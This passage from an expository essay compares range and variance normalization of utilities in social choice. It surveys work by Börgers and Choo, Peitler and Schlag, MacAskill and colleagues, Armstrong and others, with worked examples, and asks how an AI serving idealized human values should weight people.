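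Earlier economists reached relative utilitarianism, the sum of range-normalized utilities, from other assumptions. Edi Karni (1998) assumed that people have the same utility if they all have the same chance of getting their best outcome and otherwise get their worst. He then required the planner to be impartial about which of two people receives an improvement of a given size. Segal (2000), in *Let's agree that all dictatorships are equally bad*, considered how to divide a society's resources. His key axiom is that giving everything to one person is equally bad whoever that person is. In the resulting sum, each person's utility is weighted by one over the highest utility they could get from those resources.

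Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, start from Arrow's conditions. If comparisons between people have to come from their preferences alone, we can judge how strongly someone prefers *x* to *y* only from how they rank both against other alternatives. Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives rules out using those rankings. They therefore weaken it so that the group's ranking can respond to intensity, and prove that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the weakened conditions.

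Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, simplify their axioms and apply them to a planner whose choices we can observe. Suppose we move a small amount of probability from Bob's worst outcome to his best. How much must we move from Ann's best to her worst to keep the planner indifferent, if nobody else is affected? A relative utilitarian always answers "the same amount". Three axioms lead to this answer:

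- *Separability*: the rate of exchange between Ann and Bob depends only on their own preferences. A planner can't give Ann extra weight because her tastes differ from everyone else's.
- *Invariance*: the rate stays the same when people change their minds only about redundant options, which everyone regards as equivalent to lotteries over the others. This stops the planner from giving people less weight because they have bad taste.
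- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which person has which preferences.

Their proof requires at least three people and more than six times as many alternatives as people.

Börgers and Choo also note that relative utilitarianism is discontinuous. Suppose Ann's normalized utility for B is 0.5 + *e* and Bob's is 0.5, so that the totals for A, B and C are 1, 1 + *e* and 1. The group prefers whichever lottery gives B the higher probability if *e* is positive, however small, and the lower probability if *e* is negative. A tiny error in an AI's estimate of Ann's idealized utility for B could therefore reverse the group's ranking of many lotteries, although the resulting loss would also be small by the group's own measure.

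### Two ways to relax Arrow's conditions

Peitler and Schlag argue that Arrow's impossibility theorem combines two restrictions on what a planner may consider when ranking a *menu* of currently feasible options. Under their version of independence of irrelevant alternatives, the planner may not use people's preferences about outcomes that are possible but not on the menu. Menu independence, which Arrow assumed without stating, requires the ranking of two options to stay the same when other options are removed from the menu. No rule can satisfy both restrictions along with strong Pareto, anonymity and the vNM conditions on the social ranking.

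Their argument against the first restriction uses an example from the economist David Pearce. A planner must choose between *x* and *y* for five kindergarten children. Four prefer *x* because it gives them 1,001 toys each instead of 1,000. The fifth prefers *y* because only *y* would cure their fatal illness. To see from the children's preferences how little the extra toy matters, we need to include outcomes that aren't on the menu, in which one of the other four dies.

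Peitler and Schlag argue against menu independence with an example borrowed from Sen. Someone may politely leave the last apple in a fruit basket but take the same apple if there is another one. Which choice is fair can depend on what else is available.

They weaken each restriction using the idea of a *comparable* option. An option is comparable to a set of others if each person is indifferent between it and some lottery over that set. Since the lottery can differ from person to person, an option is comparable exactly when nobody thinks it is better than their best option in the set or worse than their worst. Peitler and Schlag prove two theorems, both for a society with *n* people and at least 2*n* + 4 possible alternatives.

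In the first theorem, the planner still ignores preferences about outcomes outside the menu. Removing options from the menu may change the ranking, but not if those options are comparable to the ones that remain. The only rule that satisfies this and the other three conditions adds up everyone's utilities, with each person's scale running from their worst to their best option on the menu.

In the second theorem, the planner's ranking never depends on the menu. It may depend on preferences about outcomes outside the menu, but it must stay the same if those preferences change only for outcomes that remain comparable to the rest. The only rule that satisfies these conditions is again a sum, but each person's scale runs from their worst to their best among *all possible* outcomes. With fewer than 2*n* + 1 alternatives, other rules also satisfy both sets of conditions.

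The proof relies on options that are best for one person and worst for everyone else. A and C are such options for Ann and Bob. Swapping Ann's and Bob's preferences over these two has the same effect as swapping the names of the options, so an anonymous planner must be indifferent between A and C. If a menu contains no options like these, we can add one for each person. They are comparable to the existing options, so adding them can't change how the planner ranks the rest. Because the planner is indifferent between these options, all the weights on range-normalized utilities must be equal.

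In the kindergarten example, the two rules choose different options. On a menu of only *x* and *y*, each child's preferred option counts 1 and the other counts 0, so *x* wins by 4 to 1. If each child values having 1,000 toys at 0.999 on a scale from dying to having 1,001 toys, normalizing over all possible outcomes gives *x* a total of 4 and *y* a total of 4.995, so the planner saves the sick child.

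Peitler and Schlag recommend the menu rule mainly for bargaining and the other rule for public policy, where governments make many decisions in sequence and should be consistent. In one of their examples, a firm with no production costs sells to equal numbers of students and adults. It can charge students $20 and adults $35, or a law can make it charge everyone $30. The law lowers students' total gain from buying from $10,000 to $2,500 and raises adults' from $61,250 to $80,000, so the combined gain in dollars rises. If the product were free, students would gain $40,000 and adults $245,000, the most each group could gain. As fractions of these maximums, students' gain falls from 0.25 to 0.06 and adults' rises from 0.25 to 0.33. Their sum falls, so the law is worse under relative utilitarianism.

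Under either normalization, the result can depend on an option that nobody would choose. Suppose Ann and Bob have a fourth option, D, which is worth −10 to Ann and 0 to Bob. Ann's range doubles to 20, so her normalized utilities for A, B and C become 1, 0.8 and 0.5, while Bob's stay at 0, 0.5 and 1. The totals are now 1, 1.3 and 1.5, and C wins instead of B. Ann has lost influence because the new option is very bad for her. Variance normalization with equal probabilities also switches to C. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) traces this complaint to Arrow in 1951 and avoids the problem with a different normalization, which ignores any option if another is better for someone and worse for nobody.

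### Equal say

Cases like this raise the question of why we should equalize the range. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, propose that a normalization should give everyone equal say, and argue that variance normalization does this best. They mostly discuss one person who is unsure which moral theory is true. The theories take the place of people, and the person's credence (degree of belief) in each theory takes the place of a weight.

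Their first argument is geometric. Someone who is indifferent between all options has no say in the group's choice. We can therefore measure a person's say by how far their list of utilities is from the nearest list whose entries are all the same. For Ann, the nearest such list has 5.33 in every place, and the ordinary straight-line distance to it is

√(4.67² + 0.67² + 5.33²) ≈ 7.12

Bob's distance is about 7.07. With *n* equally weighted options, this distance is √*n* times the standard deviation, so equalizing people's distances also equalizes their variances.

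But the answer depends on how we measure distance. If we use only the largest difference between the two lists, the distance is half the range, which leads to range normalization. If we add up all the differences, ignoring their signs, we equalize the average distance from each person's median utility. MacAskill and colleagues prefer straight-line distance because it treats all directions alike, but they accept that this argument isn't conclusive by itself.

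Their second argument comes from the theory of voting power. Suppose we don't yet know what other people want, and we give Ann's utilities very slightly more weight. This changes the choice between two options only if the others' totals for them are almost equal. The chance of that is proportional to the difference between Ann's utilities for the two options, because a larger difference can overturn a larger gap. When her extra weight does change the choice, she gains that difference. Her expected gain is therefore proportional to the square of the difference.

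For Ann, the squared differences in utility between A and B, B and C, and A and C are 16, 36 and 100, for a total of 152. For Bob they are 25, 25 and 100, for a total of 150. The average squared difference between two randomly chosen options is always twice the variance. So for a little extra weight to be worth the same to everyone on the normalized scale, we have to equalize variances.

The formal proof assumes that we are equally ignorant about all the options and that whether one option is available doesn't depend on which others are available. If we cared only about the *chance* of changing the choice, we would equalize the average difference without squaring it. MacAskill and colleagues think that people should also care how much they gain, since getting your way on a trivial matter gives you little say. This is the more informative of their two arguments because it connects the variance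 with something a person could want from a procedure, while the first works only if we already prefer one kind of distance.

### The 1% absolutist

MacAskill and colleagues also object more directly to range normalization. In their example, Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that divides all actions into the permissible and the forbidden, and forbids lying. A murderer is at her door, and she can save her family by lying.

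Range normalization makes the lie as bad on the absolutist theory as going from the best outcome to the worst is on the utilitarian theory. If a saved life counts as one happy life, saving a family of four is worth 4 out of 20 billion on the utilitarian scale. Multiplied by Sophie's 0.99 credence in the utilitarian theory, this is about 0.0000000002, compared with 0.01 for not lying. Sophie must therefore tell the truth, even if her credence in the absolutist theory were only one in a hundred million.

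The same thing can happen with people. Suppose there are 100 equally likely options. Carl's range-normalized utility is 1 for half of them and 0 for the other half. Dora's is 1 for one option, 0 for another and very close to 0.5 for the other 98. Range normalization gives them equal weights, but Carl decides almost every choice on which they disagree, because Dora is nearly indifferent between most of the options. Carl's standard deviation is 0.5 and Dora's is about 0.07, so variance normalization gives Dora about seven times Carl's weight.

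That large correction has a drawback when Dora's worst option comes up. The gap between that option and an ordinary one is about seven standard deviations, while the gap between Carl's two kinds of option is only two. Dora therefore outweighs three people like Carl in that decision. Variance normalization gives someone with rare, extreme concerns a large influence on a few choices and someone like Carl a moderate influence on many, rather than giving everyone equal influence on every choice.

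MacAskill and colleagues reject two other proposals more quickly. Sen once mentioned a rule that amounts to equalizing the distance between each person's average and worst options, and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli suggested equalizing the distance between the average and the best. Under either rule, someone whose preferences are the exact opposite of Ann's could get a different weight from hers for no apparent reason.

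### Narrow and broad normalization

A *narrow* rule normalizes people's utilities separately for each decision, using only the options available in that decision, while a *broad* rule uses one scale for all decisions. Peitler and Schlag's first theorem leads to narrow range normalization, and their second leads to a broad version.

Narrow rules can go round in circles. MacAskill and colleagues show this with three theories, which we can replace with ten people:

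| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of four people | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Each of three people | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Each of three others | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When only two options are available, a narrow rule of either kind gives everyone a utility difference of the same size between them, so the decision becomes a majority vote. The group chooses B over A and C over B, each by seven to three, and A over C by six to four. If we instead fix everyone's scale over all three options, the group ranks C first, then B, then A, whichever two are available.

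Narrow rules also can't treat a decision as more important to one person than to another. Whether to tell a lie may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a follower of Kant, but when there are only two options, a narrow rule gives both people the same stake.

The main drawback of a broad rule is that we need to know where each option falls among everything a person might ever face. MacAskill and colleagues reply that they aim to say which choices are correct, and that practical methods are a separate question. A commenter on Armstrong's post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* points out that variance has one practical advantage, which is that we can estimate it from a random sample of options. Range normalization uses only the best and worst options, which a sample will often miss.

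### Duplicates and the colour of a star

Stuart Armstrong worked on these methods with MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord but reached a different conclusion. Armstrong thinks that none of the rules they studied was clearly better than the others in every way, and that range normalization, the crudest of them, has the best formal properties.

One of these properties is whether duplicating an option can change the ranking. Listing an option twice doesn't change anyone's best or worst outcome, so it doesn't affect range normalization, but it can change the variance. When A, B and C each appear once, variance normalization ranks C just above A. Adding an exact copy of A and counting all four options equally lowers Ann's standard deviation to 4.09 and raises Bob's to 4.15, which moves A above C.

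We could reply that two copies of A should split the probability that A had before. This works if someone has merely described one option in more detail. But Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, objects that it doesn't help if the copy is an additional option that everyone values the same as A. The two options together are then more probable than A was alone, so the variance can still change, even though it's hard to see why the new option should affect anyone's influence.

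Armstrong is more worried about irrelevant distinctions. He normalizes over *policies*, which specify what to do in every situation that might arise. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a decision that only Ann cares about and a 50% chance of one that only Bob cares about, and that the utilities of the options in each decision have a standard deviation of *s* for the person who cares about it. If all policies count equally, each person's expected utility has a standard deviation of *s*/2, so Ann and Bob get equal weights.

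Now suppose the decision that matters to Bob comes in two equally likely versions, which differ only in whether the light from a distant star is slightly redder or bluer. A policy can now specify a different choice for each version. Bob's expected utility is the sum of two independent parts, each with a standard deviation of *s*/4, and

√((*s*/4)² + (*s*/4)²) ≈ 0.35*s*

Bob's weight has risen to about 1.4 times Ann's, although neither of them cares about the star. Bob's range stays the same, because his best policy still makes the best choice in both versions and his worst policy makes the worst choice in both.

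This is a strong objection to equalizing variance over policies, since any decision has countless irrelevant details. It is weaker against the version MacAskill and colleagues prefer. They calculate the variance separately for each decision and then average over the decisions a person might face. If Bob's decision splits into two versions, each with half the probability, that average stays the same.

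### When everyone loses

Gustafsson's main objection is that a normalization can recommend a plan that is worse, according to every theory, than another available plan. Suppose you have a credence of 1/2 in each of two moral theories, and you will soon learn something that raises one credence to 0.6 and lowers the other to 0.4. You will then choose between a safe option, worth 4 according to both theories, and a risky option, worth 5 according to the theory that gained credence and 1 according to the other.

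With only two options, both narrow range normalization and narrow variance normalization treat the theories' stakes as equal, so the theory with the higher credence wins. You will therefore take the risky option whatever you learn. But if the first theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the news will favour it, so the plan's expected value according to that theory is

0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4

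The second theory gives the same result. Both theories rank your plan below always choosing the safe option, which is worth 4.

This can happen to a group even without new information. Suppose three people vote on three proposals in turn. Each proposal gives two people 1 unit of utility each and takes 3 units from the third, with a different person losing each time. A narrow rule accepts every proposal by two to one, so each person ends up with 1 + 1 − 3 = −1 and would have been better off if the group had rejected all three.

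Gustafsson objects to two remedies. The obvious one is to normalize over more options. But some moral theories place no limit on how good or bad things can be, so they have no finite range over all possible options, and their variance may be undefined too. The probability measure that MacAskill and colleagues use can keep the variance finite, but Gustafsson considers it ad hoc. The other remedy is to treat whole plans as the options and stick to the best plan. What you should do at the end would then depend partly on plans you can no longer carry out, which he finds implausible.

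These replies are less damaging for people who choose among a finite number of outcomes, because their ranges and variances all exist. Gustafsson also accepts that maximizing expected value avoids the problem as long as we keep the same exchange rate between theories, even if that rate is arbitrary. A weighted sum with fixed weights avoids it too, because the three proposals together make everyone worse off and so can't all increase the sum. The objection therefore shows that a scale shouldn't change from one decision to the next, and it counts equally against narrow range and narrow variance normalization.

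### Wishes that nobody can fulfil

A broad scale also has a problem. Suppose Ann wants the number of stars in the galaxy to be odd, which nobody can affect, and this is worth 30 to her. If we normalize over all conceivable outcomes, her range grows from 10 to 40. Leaving the stars aside, her utilities for A, B and C are now only 0.25, 0.15 and 0. The totals are 0.25, 0.65 and 1, so C wins, and Ann has lost influence on the choice because of a wish that has nothing to do with it.

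Variance normalization does no better. If an odd number and an even number of stars are equally likely, Ann's standard deviation rises from about 4 to almost 16, and C wins again. In both cases, Bob gains by not caring about the stars.

Armstrong avoids this result by normalizing each person's *expected* utility from the policies the agent could follow. The chance of an odd number of stars is the same under every policy, so it adds the same amount to all of Ann's expected utilities and doesn't affect their range or variance. But her influence then depends on what the agent can do. If it acquired the power to destroy a star, Ann's wish about the stars would count towards her range, and she would lose influence over A, B and C without having changed her mind. This is awkward in a rule for a very capable AI, whose options may keep expanding.

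A commenter on Armstrong's post suggests equalizing the value of a dollar instead, since most real decisions concern small changes, not the best and worst conceivable worlds. That would make the stars irrelevant, but it can give strange results for theories in which money hardly matters, a problem acknowledged in the same discussion.

In the later post *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, Armstrong tried a different benchmark, the outcome of letting a randomly chosen person decide. Each person's utilities are divided by the gap between their best outcome and what they would expect from the random choice. He noticed that this method counts majorities twice. If nine people are like Ann and one is like Bob, a random choice gives A nine times out of ten. The maximum utility for everyone is 10, but each of the nine expects 9 and Bob expects 1. Dividing by these gaps of 1 and 9 gives each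 of the nine people nine times Bob's weight, in addition to their advantage in numbers.

### True comparisons or fair treatment?

A normalization could be a claim about how strongly people want things. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that the only way to compare the strength of preferences between people is to give everyone's best outcome the same value, and likewise everyone's worst. MacAskill and colleagues reply that other statistical methods are available, and distinguish three possible aims of normalizing. The first is to find out how utilities actually compare. The second is fairness, where we know that some people's utilities have a wider range but decide not to let those people dominate. The third is to find a reasonable basis for agreement when we think there is no fact about how utilities compare.

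They don't choose between these aims, and they disagree among themselves about whether equal say bears on how theories really compare. Their argument from voting power supports the second and third aims much better than the first. It shows that variance normalization distributes influence evenly in a certain sense, and we can distribute influence evenly whether or not people care equally.

The economists who defend range normalization mostly don't claim that it reveals anything about people's feelings. Karni and Weymark call their measure a normative judgment that treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they don't. They accept that there could be an objective measure of well-being that differs from theirs, but doubt that it should determine the social ranking, because people with greater capacities would then count for more. Börgers and Choo make no recommendation,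 since their axioms describe how a planner might behave. Peitler and Schlag present each of their two rules as a judgment about what a planner may take into account.

Fairness is also the better justification for normalization when people report their own utilities. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) points out that normalization prevents anyone from dominating the sum just by reporting enormous numbers. But Armstrong notes that every normalization of this kind sometimes rewards a person for misreporting the relative values of their options.

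Both rules cancel the tripling of Ann's utilities even if she really has come to care more. That is a mistake if the aim is to measure her preferences, but it may be acceptable if the aim is to share influence, since a person who comes to care more about everything doesn't obviously deserve more influence over the group's decisions.

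## Does it matter whether utilities are normalized before or after idealization?

Normalization adds a third step to idealizing and adding, and the designer has to decide where to put it. In the group-first order, we have to normalize people's present utilities, because utilities must be on a common scale before we can add them. In the individual-first order, we can either normalize present utilities and keep the resulting weights, or wait and normalize idealized utilities. Waiting makes the two orders agree again when reflection triples Ann's utilities, but it makes them disagree in cases where they agreed under the plain sum.

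### What waiting repairs

If we normalize after idealization, normalization cancels the tripling of Ann's utilities. The range-normalized totals for A, B and C stay at 1, 1.1 and 1, so B wins whether we normalize before or after. The same is true for any other slope, even one we don't know.

The method also cancels meaningful differences in slope. In an example from *Rational Bargaining* (2026), two people bargain over an item that only one of them can have. One would pay $100 for it and the other $50, so it seems reasonable to give it to the first. Range normalization gives each person 1 for getting the item and 0 for not getting it, so their claims tie. *Rational Bargaining* points out that using the dollar amounts requires giving up the axiom that rescaling a person's utilities never affects the result. If the first person would have paid only $50 before reflection showed them that the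 item was worth more, normalizing after reflection would erase what they had learned.

When idealization squares utilities, normalizing afterward doesn't make the individual-first and group-first orders agree. Ann's squared utilities normalize to 1, 0.36 and 0 for A, B and C, and Bob's to 0, 0.25 and 1. B's total is 0.61, against 1 each for A and C, so B still comes last in the individual-first order, while it comes first in the group-first order.

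### Learning now changes people's weights

When Ann and Bob learned that choosing A leads to C half the time, the plain totals stayed at 10, 11 and 10. If we normalize after they learn this, the result changes:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann after learning | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Bob after learning | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Ann, range | 0.83 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob, range | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Sum, range** | **0.83** | **1** | **1** |

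B now only ties with C. The news has reduced Ann's range from 10 to 6 and Bob's from 10 to 5, so Bob's weight is now 1.2 times Ann's. Neither has changed their mind about any final result, but Bob has gained influence because his worst option is no longer as bad. Variance normalization has a milder version of the same problem. With equal probabilities for the three options, B still wins, but Bob's weight rises from 1.01 to 1.11 times Ann's.

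People keep their relative weights only if reflection multiplies everyone's utility range, or everyone's standard deviation, by the same factor. Applying the same linear change to everyone's utility function isn't enough, because the effect on a person's range depends on which options that person liked best and least.

In *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, Brandl (2020) describes a rule that avoids this problem when people share the same probabilities. The rule normalizes each person's utilities over final outcomes and averages people's beliefs separately. Learning where A leads then changes the probabilities but not the scales. Choosing A is worth 0.5 to both Ann and Bob, so the totals are again 1, 1.1 and 1, and B wins. Brandl proves that, with at least three people and four outcomes, this is the only rule that meets six conditions. One condition makes each person's weight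 depend only on their own preferences. Another, similar to Börgers and Choo's invariance axiom, requires the group to ignore changes in people's preferences about redundant options.

If people start with different probabilities, averaging their beliefs before they learn something can still give a different result from averaging them afterward, as it did for Yang's two experts. The rule also can't keep the scales fixed when reflection changes what people think of the final outcomes themselves.

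### Ann learns to dread D

Suppose a fourth outcome, D, is currently worth 0 to both Ann and Bob. Their ranges are still 10, so the normalized totals for A, B, C and D are 1, 1.1, 1 and 0. Ann then thinks hard about what D would be like and comes to value it at −90, while all their other utilities stay the same.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann after reflection | 10 | 6 | 0 | −90 |
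| Bob after reflection | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| **Plain sum** | **10** | **11** | **10** | **−90** |
| Ann, range | 1 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Bob, range | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| **Sum, range** | **1.00** | **1.46** | **1.90** | **0** |

The plain sum still favours B, but the range-normalized sum favours C, Bob's favourite, because Ann has learned to dread something else. Her range has grown from 10 to 100, so her preferences among A, B and C count a tenth as much as before.

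Someone who wants to give everyone equal say could reply that Ann has used her influence to avoid D. That would be fair if other people wanted D. But D already had the lowest total before she reflected, so she has given up her influence over A, B and C without gaining any protection she lacked.

A much smaller change would have been enough, since B and C tie once Ann's utility for D falls to −2, and C wins if it falls any further. But if Bob came to dread D as much as Ann does, both ranges would be 100. The totals for A, B and C would be 1.90, 1.91 and 1.90, and B would win again.

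Variance normalization with four equally likely outcomes gives a similar result. Ann's standard deviation rises from 4.2 to 41.4 while Bob's stays at 4.1, and C wins. Unlike range normalization, this method can give an unlikely outcome less importance. If D has a probability of 0.01 and the others have 0.33 each, Ann's standard deviation rises only from 4.1 to 10.3. Bob's weight is still about 2.5 times hers, so C still wins.

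An unlikely extreme outcome increases a person's variance by roughly its probability times the square of its distance from that person's average. For B to win, D's probability would have to be below about 0.08%. If D were ten times as far from the other outcomes, its probability would have to be about a hundred times smaller to have the same effect.

### Which outcomes should count?

A designer could avoid the problem by leaving D out of the normalization, which makes B win. But suppose there is also an outcome E, worth −90 to Bob and 0 to Ann. If we include E and leave out D, Bob's range is 100 and Ann's is 10. The totals for A, B and C are then 1.90, 1.55 and 1.00, so A wins. The designer can therefore make any of the three win by choosing which outcomes to include.

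Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner who can choose the context to suit each application can justify almost any social choice. They therefore recommend keeping to one of their two rules, which normalize over either the feasible options or all possible options. The first rule leaves out D if D isn't feasible, but it lets people's scales change from one decision to the next, while the second has to include D.

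It's not clear whether "everything possible" should include outcomes that nobody had thought of before reflecting. People who know more can imagine more outcomes, including terrible ones. If Ann is the first to think of D, she loses influence over A, B and C because she has the better imagination. People may find more such outcomes the longer they reflect, and those who find the worst ones lose the most influence.

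We could instead fix the list of outcomes used for normalization before anyone reflects, and still count new outcomes in the sum. Ann's range would then stay at 10. Her loss from getting D instead of C would count as 9, while the difference between Bob's best and worst outcomes would count as 1. Reducing the probability that Ann gets D instead of C by 1/9 would therefore matter as much to the group as giving Bob his best outcome instead of his worst. That may be right if D is so terrible for her, but range normalization is partly meant to prevent one person's strong preferences from outweighing everyone else's.

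Normalizing over a short list of outcomes also removes real changes in intensity. Suppose Ann comes to care three times as much about A and B relative to leisure, so that her utilities are 30 + *m*, 18 + *m* and *m* with *m* days of leisure. If we normalize over A, B and C with *m* fixed, the change disappears. If we also include every amount of leisure from 0 to 10 days, Ann's range is 40 and Bob's is 20. Getting A instead of C then raises Ann's normalized utility by 0.75 and lowers Bob's by 0.5, so her stake is 1.5 times his. With up to 100 days of leisure, it is about 2.5 times his, closer to the full tripling.

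So the designer can't simply keep the list short. Adding outcomes whose value to people stays the same, such as leisure, preserves more of what Ann learned about A and B, but adding outcomes like D dilutes her influence. Before people have reflected, we may not know which kind we are adding.

### A measure that learning doesn't change

Variance normalization also requires a probability for each option, and learning can change these probabilities. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord consider using a person's current credences about which options will come up. But the scales would then shift whenever the person made a decision or learned something about the world. This is a problem if normalization is supposed to measure how moral theories really compare, because the result shouldn't depend on what one person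 happens to know.

They therefore propose using the person's *fundamental prior*, meaning the credences the person starts from before taking any evidence into account. These credences never change, so the measure stays fixed too. On some views of probability, the fundamental prior is just a psychological fact about the person, while on others there are facts about what it ought to be.

People can have different priors, so the scales may differ between people anyway, and one might ask why they shouldn't also differ over time. MacAskill and colleagues answer that, with an updated measure, someone might have to choose an option while knowing that they would then wish they had chosen another. They think this is a good reason to reject the updated measure, although they note that their arguments for variance normalization would also work with it.

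The problem arises in Ann and Bob's case after Ann has learned to dread D. If D has a probability of 0.01, the group chooses C. Now suppose that choosing C reduces the probability of D coming up again to 0.0001. Ann's standard deviation falls from 10.3 to 4.2, her weight more than doubles, and the group wishes it had chosen B, even though nobody's opinion of any outcome has changed.

Normalizing several people's utilities requires using one prior for all of them. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this isn't an extra burden, because anyone who combines people's utilities already needs a single set of probabilities, given conflicts like the one Mongin proved.

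A fixed measure works well for moral theories but less well for people who reflect. A moral theory gives the same values to the same options however much we learn, so fixing the measure also fixes the theory's scale. Ann's utility function, however, changes when she reflects. In the earlier example with a probability of 0.01 for D, her standard deviation rose from 4.1 to 10.3 even though the probabilities stayed the same. This is because the prior determines how much D counts towards her average but not how bad D is for her. To keep her weight fixed, we have to calculate it from the utilities she had before reflecting.

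### Normalizing once and keeping the weights

Suppose we normalize Ann's and Bob's present utilities, which gives each of them a weight of 1/10, and then keep those weights after reflection. For the group-first order, suppose that stretching Ann's scale leaves the group's ranking unchanged and that learning to dread D lowers the group's total for D accordingly. These are the winners under range normalization:

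| What reflection does | Individual-first, normalizing after reflection | Individual-first, keeping the starting weights | Group-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples Ann's utilities | B | A | B |
| Teaches both that A leads to C half the time | B and C tie | B | B |
| Makes Ann dread D | C | B | B |

Keeping the starting weights gives the same results as the plain sum. Shared facts and Ann's dread of D no longer change the choice among A, B and C, but tripling her utilities does. We also need to know that her idealized utilities are in the same unit as her present ones, which we can't learn from her choices among these outcomes alone.

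There is a good argument for fixing the weights early if people don't yet know how much a decision will matter to them. Suppose Ann and Bob must choose between X, Y and a compromise, Z. They will soon learn which of them the choice affects more, and they agree that the probability is 1/2 for each of them.

| | X | Z | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, if it affects her more | 8 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Bob, if it affects Ann more | 0 | 1.2 | 2 |
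| Ann, if it affects Bob more | 2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Bob, if it affects him more | 0 | 4.8 | 8 |

If we normalize after they find out, Z always wins by 1.2 to 1, and Ann and Bob each have an expected utility of 3. If we normalize beforehand, over plans for both cases, each has a utility range of 5, so they get equal weights. The group then chooses X if the decision affects Ann more and Y if it affects Bob more, and each has an expected utility of 4. Both would therefore ask us to normalize before they find out.

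Myerson's *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (1981) proves that a rule must be utilitarian if it always makes Pareto-optimal choices and satisfies a linearity condition about whether society evaluates its options before or after uncertainties are resolved. Pivato's *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* (2007) considers people who must agree on a rule for a long series of future problems and are equally likely to end up in any position. For a certain class of problems, the plain sum gives them the highest expected utility, and relative utilitarianism gives them the highest among rules that don't depend on how each person's utilities are scaled.

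Ann and Bob's choice fits this pattern. A rule that ignores scales must treat the two cases alike, so its best choice for someone who might be either person is Z, which gives an expected utility of 3. Always choosing X or Y gives 2.5, while choosing by the plain sum gives 4. Normalizing late is therefore reasonable for a designer who thinks the original scales are meaningless, but it discards useful information if they aren't.

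Fixed weights can become very lopsided, though. Wei Dai raised this problem in a comment on Armstrong's *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, using total utilitarianism, which values a universe by all the welfare in it. Suppose Tara wants as many happy lives as possible, while Uma's concerns matter equally in a universe of any size. There is a 99% chance that the universe has room for 1 unit of happy lives and a 1% chance that it has room for 1,000. The most Tara can expect is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99, so we divide her utilities by 10.99. Her stake is then 91 times Uma's if the universe turns out to be large, and about one eleventh of Uma's if it turns out to be small.

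Armstrong replied that we could normalize separately for each possible size. Tara and Uma would then have equal stakes in either universe. But this is the same as normalizing after they learn the size, so it gives up the advantage of deciding early.

Dai defends uneven weights by arguing that a total utilitarian should have agreed to give up influence in small universes in exchange for more in large ones, and that it would then be rational to act as if they had. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, however, Dai accepts that a total utilitarian might not be convinced. If Tara is in a small universe, she can object that she never made the deal and will get nothing in return.

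Starting weights also depend on how much people have already thought about their worst outcomes. Suppose Bob already values E at −90, while Ann still values both D and E at 0. Ann's range is 10 and Bob's is 100, so she gets ten times his weight. She then reflects and comes to value D at −90. Both ranges are now 100, so normalizing again would give them equal weights, and the group would choose B. If we keep the starting weights, the group chooses A, and Bob gets a tenth of Ann's weight because he understood his worst outcome before she did hers.

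## When the two orders disagree, which weights should an AI that serves idealized values use?

In the original proposal for CEV, Yudkowsky wrote that a minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, unmuddled preference of 10%. A preference is muddled if it contradicts itself, as when someone would complain whether or not they got a banana. If we ignore muddle and add utilities, the 10% win when each of them cares more than six times as much as each member of the majority. That comparison is meaningful only if people's idealized utilities share a scale, and CEV doesn't provide one.

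In his 2004 text, Yudkowsky said a wish should count for more when it comes with stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy, but he gave no way to measure emotional intensity. The two criteria can conflict, because someone who has become calm and certain may have a settled philosophy but weaker emotions. He also wanted people to be able to block a plan more easily than they could bring one about, whereas a weighted sum treats gains and losses of the same size alike. Later in the text he made all these rules optional, because a rule that requires compromise is hard to remove once it is in place.

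The later CEV page on Arbital instead describes an approach based on a parliamentary model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Each person has a delegate with the same limited amount of influence, and a delegate who cares a great deal about one decision can use most of that influence on it. A vegan's delegate, for example, might use it to protect animals. "Strong" now means strong compared with the person's other concerns. Giving every delegate equal influence normalizes preferences across people, so someone who came to care three times as much about everything would have no more influence than before.

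### Mennen's argument for adding

In *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, Mennen argues that an AI acting for everyone has to maximize a weighted sum of their utilities, since any other rule could lead it to a choice that is worse for everyone. The premises are close to Harsanyi's, but Mennen replaces Pareto indifference with the premises that the AI prefers one option to another whenever everybody does, and that everybody agrees about at least one pair of options.

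An example from the comments shows that an AI that doesn't add utilities can leave everyone worse off in expectation. Suppose P gives Ann a utility of 0 and Bob 4, Q gives each of them 1, and R gives Ann 4 and Bob 0. The AI is equally likely to face a choice between P and Q or a choice between Q and R. If it always favours whoever would be worst off, it chooses Q in both cases, and Ann and Bob each expect 1. If it adds their utilities, it chooses P in the first case and R in the second, and each expects 2.

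This is a good reason to add utilities, but it doesn't determine the weights. Some readers worried about a "utility monster", a person who gets so much more utility than others that the AI sacrifices everyone else. One reply was that we can multiply the monster's utilities by a small number. A commenter accepted that there is no objective way to define an unbiased normalization, so people could insist on one that favours them.

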